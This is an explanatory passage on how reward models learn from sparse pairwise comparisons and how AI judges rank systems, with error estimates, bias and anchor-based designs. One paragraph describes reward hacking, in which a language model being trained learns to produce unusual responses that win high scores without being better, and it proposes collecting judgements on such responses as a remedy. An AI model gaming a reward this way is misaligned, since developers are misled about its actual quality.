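A reward model can learn from sparse comparisons because it predicts a response's score from its text, rather than estimating each response's score separately. If judges tend to prefer responses that answer the question directly, the model can learn this from thousands of different pairs and apply it to a response that nobody has judged. Models that predict how safe a street looks from sparse votes on photographs work in the same way.

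A simple case shows what replaces the growth rule. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d known features, so the fit has to estimate d weights. If the comparisons are fairly even and the features vary enough, the average squared error in the predicted gap between two similar responses is about:

error variance ≈ 4d / m

With 500 features and 50,000 comparisons, the variance is 0.04, which gives a standard error of 0.2 logits (35 Elo points). The formula doesn't include the number of responses, N, so it makes little difference whether the comparisons cover 5,000 responses or 100,000, provided the smaller set is just as varied.

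A neural network learns its own features, so there is no obvious value of d to put into the formula. The number of comparisons needed depends on the network, on how complicated people's preferences are and on how varied the prompts and responses are. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning is faster when preferences are more clear-cut (a larger margin) and when the set of comparisons is better connected. Developers can measure how much data they need by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data and checking how well each version predicts unseen judgements.

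Some problems with the scores can remain even after more comparisons of the same kind. During reinforcement learning, the language model may learn to produce unusual responses that get high scores without being any better, which is known as reward hacking. Judges may never have seen similar responses, so the remedy is to collect judgements on these rather than on more ordinary ones. Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare, because the comparisons leave each prompt with its own arbitrary zero point.

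### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to make the comparisons, to rank systems and to label training data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, though the models tend to favour answers in certain positions and of certain lengths. Even if a model agrees with people on most pairs, the final ranking from its judgements may differ from the ranking from theirs.

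AI judges also seem to do better when they compare than when they rate. Li and colleagues tested the same small open model both ways on edited images. It agreed with people's choices 58% of the time when it scored each image separately and 84% when it compared the two directly. On a common set of editing prompts, the ranking of image-editing systems based on comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Arena's human ranking, while the ranking based on separate scores had 0.36. These correlations involve few systems, and the match was weaker on harder tasks, with a correlation of only 0.50 for edits that combined several images.

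AI judgements are cheap enough to compare every pair in a small collection. Braun and Forell had AI judges do this, showing them each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position. For N texts, this takes N(N − 1) judgements from each judge, which is 9,900 for 100 texts and 999,000 for 1,000. The choice of pairs therefore still matters for larger collections, even with AI judges.

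*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested a design that needs fewer comparisons, in which an AI judge compares every model with one reference model. For the 12 reference models with the best reported results, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.96 with the ranking from comparing all pairs, so the two put at least 95% of model pairs in the same order. But its tau with Arena's human ranking was only 0.43 to 0.54, or 71% to 77% of pairs in the same order. The judge's differences from human voters therefore affected the ranking far more than the omitted comparisons did.

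More AI judgements reduce random error but not a bias that the judge applies every time. Suppose an AI judge overrates one model's long answers by 50 points. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that model's score is at least 35 points, so the bias is hard to see. With 10,000, the standard error may be as low as 3.5 points, so the score looks precise but is still 50 points too high. Asking the same judge about the same pair again helps even less, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

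When human judgements are limited, it is better to have people judge a random sample of the pairs that the AI model has already judged. With 1,000 such pairs, the researcher can estimate their rate of agreement to within about 3 percentage points and check whether the disagreements favour longer answers or particular models.
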